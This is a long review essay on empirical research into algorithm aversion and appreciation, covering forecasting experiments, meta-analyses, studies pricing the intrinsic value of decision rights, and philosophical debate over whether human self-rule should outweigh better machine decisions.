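# Do People Prefer Human Authority over Better Machine Decisions? The Empirical Evidence

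## What the question asks and how a study could answer it

Human authority over a decision means that a person or group of people, not a machine, has the final say. Courts, hospitals, employers and government agencies now use algorithms (procedures that computers follow, often learned from data) to forecast events, rank applicants and recommend treatments or rulings. On some of these tasks, the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the people who would otherwise decide. Researchers in psychology, economics, law and political science have therefore studied whether people still want a human to decide when a machine decides better, and why.

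### The dispute

Some writers hold that even a machine with better judgment should leave important decisions to people, because people value governing themselves. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) sketched a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He saw an advantage in the plan because humanity would never hand its destiny to any external god, even a "humane" one, although he preferred such a god to extinction.

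In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) similarly argues, about the software that already shapes much of social life, that a community does not determine its own affairs if others set its basic norms, however good those norms are. Lazar imagines a virtual city in which software makes it impossible to break the rules, so nobody has to be threatened or punished. Someone still chose the rules, and Lazar argues that we must ask what gave them the right to do so. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) adds that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable mental ability. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority on six dimensions, including legitimacy and accountability, and finds structural failures on four.

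The opposing view is that people distrust machines, and that they would have no reason to once the machines were good enough. In an online discussion titled *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), one writer argues that the rule of law is mostly a response to incomplete trust in government. The writer sees no reason to constrain a ruler with rules if it is both benevolent and superintelligent. The legal scholar Woods, in *Robophobia*, treats the preference for worse-performing humans as a harmful bias and says the crucial question is whether an algorithm outperforms current methods. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, think some resistance to algorithms is reasonable, but they suggest that solid data on performance could weaken even moral objections.

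Part of this disagreement is about facts. If people object to machines only because they think machines decide badly, the objections should shrink as machines improve and people learn of it. If people also care who decides, some objection should remain. Under either explanation, we would expect most people today to say that a human should decide, so a survey with that result cannot show which explanation is correct.

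### Four explanations

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for choosing human judgment over an algorithm's, or rating it more highly, even when the algorithm does at least as well. Algorithm appreciation means giving an algorithm's judgment more weight than a person's. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that some authors also speak of algorithm aversion when nobody knows which decider is better, or even when the human is better and the preference is not a mistake. In all these uses, the term doesn't specify why people make these choices. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates aversion based on beliefs about ability from aversion based on a dislike of choosing an algorithm. One of the explanations below concerns beliefs about ability, and the rest concern different preferences.

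Performance distrust is when people reject a machine because they believe it decides worse than a human. They may believe this because, for example, they don't know why algorithms do well, forgive a doctor's mistakes more readily than a program's, or suspect that the program overlooks something about their case. Whatever the reason, the objection should fade once people learn, and believe, that the machine decides better.

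Decision autonomy is the desire to make one's own decisions rather than leave them to a machine or another person. According to Sunstein and Gaffe, some people value choosing for its own sake, some want the credit or blame for the result, and some want to learn by making mistakes. Their example is a traveller who plans a holiday without help because planning is part of the fun, despite knowing that an algorithm would plan a better one. They also note that other people find choosing stressful and are glad to avoid it, which can lead them to prefer algorithms.

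Human-decider preference is wanting a person rather than a machine to decide about oneself or others, even when the person's decisions are no better or are worse. It does not involve wanting to make the decision oneself. A defendant, for example, cannot pass his own sentence but may still want a human judge. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a moral judgment, or sometimes a bare feeling, that humans ought to make certain decisions, such as those on bail or asylum. Morewedge (2022), in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, proposes that the preference, when it leads to worse results, comes from biased evaluations of oneself and other humans rather than from a general dislike of algorithms. This makes the preference harder to separate from a mistaken belief about performance. To the extent that people overrate how well humans decide, accurate figures ought to weaken their preference.

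Collective self-rule is the preference that a community, or humanity, govern itself even if an outsider would govern better. The outsider need not be a machine, since a colony may demand independence from a competent foreign administration even though the administrators are human. Collective self-rule is also not just decision autonomy on a larger scale, because a citizen with one vote among millions decides almost nothing alone.

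A study can distinguish between the explanations by varying how good the machine is, who else could decide, and what people must give up to keep the decision.

| Explanation | People believe the machine decides better | The alternative decider is another human | Keeping the decision costs money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance distrust | The preference for a human fades | People choose whoever they think decides better | They pay only for the better results they expect |
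| Decision autonomy | They still keep their own decisions | They resist a person as much as a machine | They pay to keep the decision from either |
| Human-decider preference | They still want a person to decide | They hand over to a better human | They pay to avoid the machine, but not to avoid another human |
| Collective self-rule | They still want the community to have the final say | They accept someone who answers to the community and resist an outsider | They accept worse results for the community |

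The control premium is the expected money a person gives up in order to keep a decision. Someone who expects to earn £6 by deciding alone and £7 by handing the decision over, and who decides alone anyway, pays a premium of £1. The calculation has to use the person's own expectations. A participant who wrongly expects to earn £8 by deciding alone also ends up poorer, but because of overconfidence, which this report classes as performance distrust. A researcher who looked only at earnings would mistake this for a preference for control.

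The amount individuals would pay is a poor measure of how much they value collective self-rule, because no single person can buy a community's independence or keep its benefits to themselves. Votes and choices between policies are better tests. Researchers could ask people, for example, whether they would accept slower growth so that their parliament keeps the final say. Most people probably hold several of these attitudes at once, so researchers should estimate how much each contributes to their choices.

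### Design features that separate them

Stated performance is what a study tells participants about how often the human and the machine decide correctly. When researchers leave it out, participants have to guess. Asked to choose between "a doctor" and "an algorithm", one person may picture a leading specialist and another a tired trainee. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, argue that some studies biased their results towards the human by giving too little information, or unequal information about the two deciders. Sunstein and Reisch (2023), in *Do People Like Algorithms?*, reported from preliminary work that even very short descriptions can change people's choices.

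Participants may not believe the error rates they are given. Many experiments include an attention check in which participants repeat a number they have just read, but this only tests whether they remember it. Someone can remember that the machine makes errors half as often as the human and still think the figure is exaggerated, or that it is true on average but wrong for an unusual case like their own. To find out what participants believe, researchers have to ask them how many errors they expect from each, or let them watch both at work.

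A related method varies the machine's error rate and the human's role independently. If people want a human involved only to catch the machine's mistakes, they should value that involvement more when the machine makes more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) set out this logic and its limits in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* A human in the process can correct errors, but also holds authority and may convey respect. A preference for human involvement at the study's lowest error rate proves little if that rate is still 10%, because many errors remain to correct. Failing to detect a change in the preference as the error rate varies also doesn't prove that there is none. Researchers therefore decide in advance how large a change they would regard as negligible, then test whether the data rule out anything larger.

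Whether participants judge the human and the machine side by side (joint evaluation) or judge only one of them (separate evaluation) also matters. An error rate of 5% means little to a person who has nothing to compare it with, and Schaap and colleagues favour joint evaluation because it lets people weigh the deciders on their merits. But seeing two numbers next to each other may also suggest to participants that the researcher wants them to focus on the numbers. Separate evaluation avoids that hint and resembles ordinary life, where a patient usually meets one doctor or one machine, but participants must again imagine the missing alternative for themselves.

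Much of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read slightly different versions of a short story and judge it. Vignettes can deal with wars, prison sentences and governments, which researchers cannot hand to a machine for a study. However, participants lose nothing by saying they would accept a worse result to have a human decide. In incentivised experiments, their choices affect how much they are paid. Sunstein and Gaffe list the gap between hypothetical answers and real decisions as an open question in the field. But incentives suit small tasks with a right answer, such as a forecast, and how people choose when a few pounds are at stake may not show what they would want from a court.

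Finally, researchers can compare the machine with the participants themselves or with another human. The two comparisons can give different results, as they did in the experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore that *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises. When participants choose between themselves and a machine, their choice mixes decision autonomy with human-decider preference and any overconfidence in their own ability. Replacing the participant with another human removes autonomy and self-confidence from the comparison. Researchers most easily forget to compare participants with another human, which shows how much of the reluctance to hand over a decision has nothing to do with machines.

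The four explanations don't cover every motive. According to *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a worker may override a good algorithm to look skilled to an employer, even if doing so hurts the firm. This looks like decision autonomy to an observer, but the behavior should disappear when nobody is watching.

### An invented example

The following study and its numbers are invented. Three hundred people are randomly split into three groups of 100. Each person can either decide which of two investment funds will do better or hand the decision over, so "the human" here is the participant.

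The 100 people in the first group can keep the decision or hand it to a computer program, and they learn nothing about the program's accuracy. Seventy keep it, which counts as choosing the human. The second group reads that people like them pick the worse fund 20 times in 100 and that the program does so 10 times in 100. In this group, 30 keep the decision. The difference of 70 − 30 = 40 points reflects beliefs about performance, because the groups differ only in what they read about accuracy. It is a net figure, since the accuracy information may have led a few people to choose the human instead of the program. The 30 who still choose the human are the residual preference, which is the preference for a human that remains after participants read that the machine does better.

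The residual preference alone could mean either that these people want to decide for themselves or only that they do not want a machine to decide. The third group helps separate these explanations because its members can hand the decision to a human adviser, who also picks the worse fund only 10 times in 100. Suppose 18 of them keep the decision. Those 18 points fit decision autonomy, since these people keep the decision even when a better human decider is available. The other 12 points (30 − 18) appear only when the alternative is a machine, so they fit human-decider preference.

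The decision concerns private savings, so it doesn't involve collective self-rule. A study of self-rule could replace the funds with a town's budget, and the adviser with a more capable official from outside whom the townspeople could not remove. People who refused both the official and the program would be defending self-rule, while those who refused only the program would be showing a preference for a human decider.

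Disbelief could still inflate the 30 points attributed to residual preference. Suppose 10 of those points come from participants who remember the program's error rate correctly but do not think it would choose better for them. These participants belong with the performance distrusters, so performance distrust rises from 40 points to 50 and true residual preference falls to 20. Which part of the residual shrinks depends on what they doubt. If they believe the figures about human advisers but not those about programs, they would have handed the decision to the adviser, so human-decider preference falls from 12 points to 2. If they think they would decide better than any adviser or program, they would have kept the decision both times, so decision autonomy falls from 18 points to 8. Allowing for disbelief, performance distrust therefore explains at least 40 points, and residual preference at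 most 30. The opposite error is also possible, since some participants may choose the program because a prominent accuracy figure makes it look like the expected answer.

A carefully measured residual preference would show what people value and perhaps what they would give up for it, but it would not by itself show that overriding the preference is wrong. Woods could accept every measurement and still call the preference a harmful bias, and for Lazar, counting preferences cannot justify a right to govern. Likewise, if people turn out to be willing to hand decisions to machines, that would not by itself show that they should. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns that people may surrender their autonomy to a smarter AI too eagerly, and treats that as a loss even when they choose it.

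## Forecasting experiments in which people reject or prefer an algorithm's judgment

Many real studies resemble the invented study of investment funds, because forecasting suits this kind of research. A forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, so researchers can measure who predicts better, show participants the results and pay them for accuracy. Statistical formulas usually do well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite an earlier review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which formulas beat human forecasters by 10% on average. They ran five experiments to find out why people so often prefer the human anyway.

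### Seeing the model make mistakes

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read the application data of real past students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile in a class ranking that combined grades, classmates' respect and early career success. The researchers also told them about a statistical model that used the same data to forecast the percentiles.

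Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 unpaid practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another made no forecasts but saw 15 of the model's and the true results. A third group made forecasts and also saw the model's, and a control group skipped the practice stage. Before making ten paid forecasts, everyone had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. Each counted forecast earned $1 if it came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

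The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Most people who knew nothing about the model's track record chose it. Those who had seen it make forecasts were far less likely to choose it, and most of them chose their own forecasts instead. Seeing their own errors did not similarly discourage people from relying on themselves, although those errors were larger (about 27 percentiles on average, compared with 23 for the model).

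People who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts had the best information, but they were among the least likely to choose the model. Across the five experiments, 610 of these 741 people saw the model beat the human, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. That difference was statistically clear in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

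The effect persisted when the model had a larger advantage. In another task, 1,036 online participants ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers, and the model's errors were about half the size of theirs. Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. In this group, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had, so a majority still chose the model after seeing its errors. The paper's title can suggest a more general refusal than these figures support.

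In the final experiment, 354 people each chose between the model's forecasts and those of someone who had taken part in the first experiment. As before, people who had seen the model err were less likely to choose it, so the effect does not depend on wanting to use one's own forecasts. People chose the model more often over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two groups took part in separate experiments.

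Participants' high expectations of the model help to explain why its errors reduced support for it so much. In the airline task, people who had not seen the model perform expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only 6. People who had seen it perform still expected about 15. Some of the lost support therefore came from people correcting an overly optimistic belief, which is reasonable. Participants also overestimated themselves, expecting about 17 exact ranks and achieving 2. Yet seeing the model perform lowered general confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, whereas seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one.

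Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, a doctoral student, later proposed another explanation. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people may prefer forecasters whose results vary widely, because they will risk a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one. They may not dislike algorithms as such. They would still be judging performance, but by the spread of results rather than the average. This explanation does not fit easily with the airline task, where participants thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right.

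### Permission to adjust the forecasts

People may accept a model they would otherwise reject if they can change its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast 20 high-school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. They told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could instead overrule the model completely on 10 of the 20 students, 73% chose it.

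The researchers then varied the size of the permitted adjustment with 816 online participants.

| What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Move each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

If people wanted to adjust forecasts to correct errors, they should have much preferred an allowance of 10 percentiles to one of 2. Someone who used the small allowance perfectly on every student would only have cut the average error from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5. The bonus fell in steps of five percentiles, so either average error earned the same 20 cents. Participants with the small allowance moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result, but not necessarily more of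 it. This seems the most natural reading, though participants may have overestimated what 2 percentiles could achieve. The wording may also have made the option more appealing, since it offered the model's forecasts with adjustments "if need be", which makes adjusting sound sensible.

People also want some control over forecasts made by another person. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, the researchers offered some participants an algorithm's forecasts and others an earlier participant's, and told both groups that the forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Permission to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share accepting the algorithm's from 46% to 69%, and the share accepting the person's from 21% to 41%. The two increases are almost the same size, as we would expect if people value decision autonomy. Without permission to adjust, participants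 were less than half as likely to accept the person's forecasts as the algorithm's, the opposite of what a preference for human deciders would predict.

Some of the reluctance also faded with use. In a further experiment, some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for a first round, while others could adjust them. All of them then chose a method for a second round, and 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Forecasts were less accurate, however, when people had too much control. In the second round, people who could adjust by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about as accurate as the model alone. People who could adjust as much as they liked were off by 20.3, and people who worked without the model by 24.5. Participants did not have to pay for control in any of these experiments,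 so the results do not measure a control premium, which later experiments do.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explaining a model could replace letting people adjust it. People may want to intervene only because they cannot see how the model works and so cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong. In the experiment, 280 people forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. The researchers told them that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average, in a system with an average demand of 190. About half of the participants also saw graphs of how the model used each input, such as temperature or humidity. Some participants could not change the model's forecasts, some could change them by up to 50 bicycles, and some could change them freely.

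Letting people adjust the model's forecasts again made them more likely to choose it. Of the people who could not change the forecasts, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% of those who could change them by up to 50. The graphs made little difference, with 63.9% of people who saw them choosing the model and 60.2% of those who did not. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that a tangible sense of control may matter more than seeing how a model works.

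The experiment is weaker evidence on that point than it looks. Only 180 participants faced the choice, so the data are compatible with any effect of showing the graphs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 18. Participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them. An allowance of 50 bicycles is also large compared with an average error of 80, so participants had good reason to think they could improve the forecasts. Indeed, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its forecasts. The experiment confirms that the effect of adjustment still existed in 2025, with a more modern model and a new task, but it doesn't show whether people wanted control or better forecasts. The best evidence that people want control itself is still the result with an allowance of 2 percentiles.

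### When people give an algorithm more weight than a person

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of aversion. In most of their experiments, participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

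Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163, and changes the guess to 153. The guess has moved 10 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

All 202 participants in the first experiment received the same advice, "163 pounds", which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and only one pound off. The experimenters told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in a past experiment. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they were told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from people. The pattern held for forecasts of where songs would place in the music charts (0.37 against 0.21) and for guesses about how attractive or funny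 someone would find a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). For the dating guesses, 119 researchers, recruited largely through a judgment and decision making mailing list, expected people to give the human advice more weight.

The preference for the algorithm's advice also held in joint evaluation. When 52 students could choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, 39 (75%) chose the algorithm.

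Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task from the 2015 experiments, without showing anyone how the model had performed. When the alternative was another participant's forecasts, 88% of people based their bonus on the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, but people had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger. The 22-point gap therefore combines overconfidence with any wish people had to make their own forecasts. It cannot reflect a preference for human deciders, because people chose the model more often when the alternative was another human.

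People with relevant experience behaved differently. The researchers asked 301 online participants and 70 professionals in US national security to make the same estimates and forecasts, including two about world politics. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or the algorithm, so their response to the algorithm could be mistaken for algorithm aversion if considered alone. With the algorithm's advice available, they forecast less accurately than the lay participants.

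Lay participants also gave the algorithm's advice too little weight. In another test, they learned that an algorithm had drawn on the estimates of 314 people. Such an average is usually more accurate than any single guess, so it should get almost full weight, but they gave it only 0.34. They gave one other person's estimate a weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been best. They therefore relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but fell further short of the best weight for the algorithm.

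These results are compatible with the 2015 experiments. Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues also found that such people were usually willing to use it. People became averse to the algorithm after watching it err, and they favored it less when the alternative was their own judgment. Both conditions are common at work, where a doctor or manager sometimes sees a system fail and compares it with their own judgment. Members of the public who look up a route or a weather forecast usually have neither experience, or have long since got used to the errors.

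The weight people give to advice is also a limited measure of reliance, because participants who give it a weight of 0.45 still make the final estimate themselves. They can adjust the algorithm's estimate as much as they like, and even a small right to adjust makes algorithms more acceptable. A high weight therefore shows that people value an algorithm's opinion, but doesn't show that they would let it decide. The choices over the bonus are better evidence of that willingness, although the participants gave up very little.

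The experiments also do not show that people like machines for their own sake. The researchers labelled the advice but did not state how accurate each source usually was, so participants probably assumed that an algorithm would do better on numerical tasks. Their preference, like performance distrust, would then depend on beliefs about accuracy, and it should fade if people learn that the algorithm does worse.

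### What the 2025 meta-analyses found

Each experiment uses particular tasks and machines, so researchers also combine the results of many experiments statistically in a meta-analysis. They convert each result to a common scale, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average responses divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual responses vary. Here a negative d means that people responded less favourably to AI than to humans.

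*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combines 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in two decades of experiments on consumers. The average effect was small (d = −0.21). On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, AI would score about 0.3 points below humans. If we drew one response to an AI and one response to a human at random, the response to the human would be higher about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

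Responses varied widely around the average. They were most negative toward AI with a physical body, such as robots, and less negative toward AI assistants or plain algorithms. They were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. The effects were smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that artificial scenarios have exaggerated the resistance.

The aversion also weakened over time and approached zero in the most recent years. This trend was clearest for cognitive responses, such as judgments of competence, as opposed to feelings or behaviour. We would expect this if distrust of AI's performance were fading as AI improved. But researchers in 2024 did not ask the same questions about the same machines as researchers in 2005, which could explain part of the trend. Zehnle and colleagues let other researchers submit new results to their data set, which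 should make it easier to see whether the trend continues.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tried to explain when people reject AI and when they prefer it. They covered 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). They propose that people prefer AI only if they see it as more capable than humans at the task and think the decision doesn't need personalization, meaning attention to the individual's circumstances. Forecasting share prices, for example, meets both conditions, while diagnosing skin cancer may fail the second even where the AI is more accurate.

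The researchers sorted decision contexts on these two dimensions and calculated the average preference in each combination. The d values below come from a version of the analysis that splits the contexts at the median of each dimension. A positive value means people preferred AI.

| | Less need for personalization | More need for personalization |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
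| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People preferred AI in only one of the four cells. This held when the researchers removed eight outliers and when they kept only the better-quality studies. Even in that cell, they estimate that 80% of new studies would produce values between −0.26 and 0.66, so the two dimensions do not predict an individual study's result very well. Curiously, people were most averse to AI where it was less capable and personalization mattered less. The framework predicts aversion there, but not that it should be stronger than where AI is less capable and personalization matters more.

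The upper right cell matters most for the question of human authority. It appears to show a residual preference, with people preferring humans even where they think AI is more capable. However, Qin and colleagues classified the contexts rather than asking every participant in every study what they believed. A patient may accept that AI diagnoses most people better and still think it would overlook something about their own case, a belief that studies of medicine have examined directly. Preferring a human for that reason would reflect performance distrust rather than a residual preference.

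The two large meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a body, whereas MIT Sloan reports that Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms. Their findings on realism also point in different directions. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to AI in their attitudes than in their behaviour, which is a reason not to rely on ratings, while Zehnle and colleagues found less aversion in more realistic studies. The two groups selected and classified studies differently, and it would be unwise to draw conclusions about robots from either meta-analysis until someone reconciles them.

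The newest articles in the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues appeared in 2022, so its results mostly describe reactions to AI before chatbots came into wide use. The meta-analysis also includes the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and the 2019 experiments by Logg and colleagues, so it puts those experiments in context but does not independently confirm them.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, analyzed 287 effect sizes from 136 studies, covering more than 119,000 people, to examine whether people accept AI as a substitute for humans. They report a "small, decreasing reluctance" overall. They focus mainly on agentic AI, meaning systems that can make decisions and act with some independence. They expected people to be more willing to accept an AI that advises than one that carries out a decision itself, because the latter takes control away from the user. They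 report that this difference in role influences acceptance, as do the AI's capability, breadth of expertise and resemblance to a human. But their definition of AI also includes ordinary forecasting algorithms and simple chatbots, and they call for more research on AI as an agent. The shrinking reluctance is therefore weaker evidence of people's willingness to hand decisions to today's autonomous systems than the emphasis on agents might suggest.

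*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments that tried to reduce aversion to algorithms. The attempts worked on average, with an effect size of 0.23. Changing the situation in which people met the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 on a measure called g, which is nearly the same as d. The most promising methods included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. The 0.23 and the average aversion of −0.21 come from different sets of studies, so subtracting one from the other cannot show that the problem can be solved. The results do show that many people's reluctance is flexible, which would be surprising if it came from a fixed attachment to human deciders. They do not show why it changed, since hearing that others use an algorithm could convince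 people that it is accurate or simply make them want to fit in.

### From accuracy to self-rule

Distrust of the model's performance explains much of people's behavior in these experiments. Participants who were more confident in the model than in the human tended to choose the model. Seeing the model err made people less likely to choose it, partly because they lost confidence in it. One of the 2015 experiments varied how accurate a forecast had to be to earn money. People who only had to come within 20 percentiles became more confident in themselves and chose the model less often than people under stricter payment rules. This looks more like overconfidence than a pure wish to decide for oneself, which should not depend on how accurate the forecast has to be.

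People in the same experiments rejected a model after watching it outperform a human, but this is consistent with performance distrust because people can see a model win without believing that it is better. In the business school task, both forecasters were usually off by more than 20 percentiles, and the model's advantage was only about 3.5. Participants saw 15 results one at a time, and many may not have noticed the difference. Afterwards, those who had seen both sets of forecasts were about equally confident in the model and in themselves. Their choice of the human is therefore not a residual preference in the strict sense.

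Something other than measured confidence also seems to affect people's choices. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, and this was more common among those who had seen the model perform. They may have wanted to make the forecasts themselves, or a five-point confidence scale may have been too crude to capture their doubts. The experiments on adjustment give some support to the idea that people want control, because participants valued being allowed to make changes that could hardly improve their results. They also wanted this control over forecasts from other people. There is much less evidence of a preference for human deciders in these tasks, where participants who had no performance record to consult usually preferred to rely on an algorithm rather than a stranger.

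Forecasting experiments hardly test collective self-rule. Each participant chooses whose forecasts will determine a small bonus for an hour or less, and the choice affects nobody else. The goal is also fixed in advance, because everyone agrees that the best forecast is the most accurate one. A community that governs itself has to decide both its goals and how to reach them, and its members may disagree about both. Someone could therefore be happy to let a model rank airports but refuse to let it set the airport tax.

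The meta-analyses are larger, but they cannot fill this gap because they average responses to many products and services. Average aversion could approach zero while people remained firmly opposed to AI in a few political roles.

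## Paying to keep a decision for oneself

The people who wanted to adjust a model's forecasts slightly did not have to pay to do so. If they valued control for its own sake, they should also have been willing to give up some money for it, and economists have tried to measure how much. This is difficult because people usually have other reasons to keep a decision, such as expecting to decide better than anyone else would or worrying that someone else would put his own interests first. Economists call the benefits from a decision's results its instrumental value, and anything a person would pay on top of that its intrinsic value. To separate the two, researchers have to find out what the results are worth to each participant, which depends partly on how much that participant dislikes risk.

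### Pricing a decision outside the game

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, solved this problem with a two-part experiment. In the first part, students in Zurich played a delegation game in pairs. One player, the principal, began with the right to run a project and could pass it to the other, the agent. Whoever held the right chose between two versions of the project, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. That player also chose an "effort" level, a number from 0 to 100 that set the percentage chance that the project would succeed. Higher numbers cost more.

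Each principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the project. If the agent had privately chosen at least that much, he ran the project. Otherwise the principal ran it herself, with the effort she had chosen for that case. Naming too low a number risked delegating when she would rather have kept the project, and naming too high a number risked the reverse. Her best answer was therefore the effort at which she was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, whatever she expected the agent to do. If the researchers had simply asked whether she wanted to delegate, her answer would have depended on that expectation.

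At that point the principal likes two gambles equally. The control lottery is her possible payoffs, and their chances, if she runs the project. The delegation lottery is her possible payoffs, and their chances, if the agent runs it with exactly the minimum effort and picks the version he prefers. If she cares only about the payoffs, the two lotteries should be worth the same to her. If she also values deciding, she will accept a control lottery that is worth less than the delegation lottery.

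In the second part, the principals put a price on each lottery. They played ten rounds of the game with different payoffs, which produced 20 lotteries, and then saw these in random order as plain gambles. Nothing on the screen mentioned delegation, and the researchers did not tell them that the gambles came from their own earlier choices. For each one, the principal stated her certainty equivalent, which is the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of the gamble. A computer then drew a sure payment at random. She received it if it was at least as high as the amount she had stated, and otherwise played the gamble, so it paid to state the amount truthfully. The value of deciding is then:

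intrinsic value = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery − certainty equivalent of the control lottery

In one of the games, a successful project paid the principal 220 points in her preferred version and 190 in the agent's, and a failed project paid 100. An effort of 60 cost 36 points. Suppose the principal is risk-neutral, so her certainty equivalent for any lottery is its average payoff. If she runs the project herself, her best effort is 60, which gives her a 60% chance of 220 − 36 = 184 points and a 40% chance of 100 − 36 = 64, for an average of 136. An agent who chose an effort of 40 would give her a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100, which also averages 136. If she places no value on deciding, she should delegate to any agent whose effort is at least 40. If she instead demands at least 60, delegating at that minimum earns her an average of 0.6 × 190 + 0.4 × 100 = 154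 points, so the intrinsic value of the decision is 154 − 136 = 18 points, or about one Swiss franc. She would turn down an agent with an effort of 55, although he would earn her about 150 points on average.

The 69 principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher than the control lotteries on average. Of these principals, 83% priced the delegation lotteries higher and 16% lower. The average difference was positive in all ten games. When the researchers doubled all the payoffs, the intrinsic value in points roughly doubled too, so it remained a similar share of the stakes. Bartling and colleagues infer that the intrinsic value could be substantial in important decisions outside the laboratory. That is possible, but participants earned about 75 francs in a session, and doubling amounts of that size is weak evidence of how people would treat a mortgage or an operation.

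The 16.7% figure also overstates how much money the principals gave up. When Bartling and colleagues compared the lotteries' average payoffs instead of the stated prices, the difference was 7.1%. This is closer to the control premium, which is measured only in expected money. The 16.7% and 7.1% figures probably differ because principals paid for their effort even when the project failed. That made the worst outcome of the control lottery worse, so risk-averse principals valued that lottery less.

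The researchers checked several other explanations. Principals who were more averse to losses did not value the decision more, as they might have if they were reluctant to part with something they already had. Feeling luckier when acting for oneself also seems an unlikely explanation, because 91% of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own payoffs. The principals did not seem to enjoy overruling people who disagreed with them either, since they valued the decision less when the two players' interests conflicted more, perhaps because a choice that also helps someone else is more comfortable to make.

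### Turning down a better adviser

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used a much simpler task, in which the alternative to choosing for oneself was to let a machine choose. Fifty participants in London repeatedly chose between two coloured shapes. In one block of trials, the better shape earned them £10 and the worse one nothing. In the other, the better shape cost them nothing and the worse one cost them £10. The researchers asked them to look for rules, "if any", that made some shapes better, but the outcomes were random and everyone got the better shape half of the time.

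Participants then faced new pairs of shapes and could leave each choice to an "artificial advisor". They knew the advisers were computer algorithms, and they saw each adviser's success rate and fee. Deciding alone was worth £5 on average in a gain trial, while a free adviser with a success rate of 80% was worth £8. Half of the advisers were worth more than deciding alone and half less, so someone trying to earn the most would have delegated half of the time.

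Participants delegated only 29% of the time. In gain trials, they kept 47% of the choices that were better delegated, but delegated only 5% of those that were better kept. The average participant was equally likely to keep or delegate a choice when delegating was worth £8.15, £3.15 more than deciding alone.

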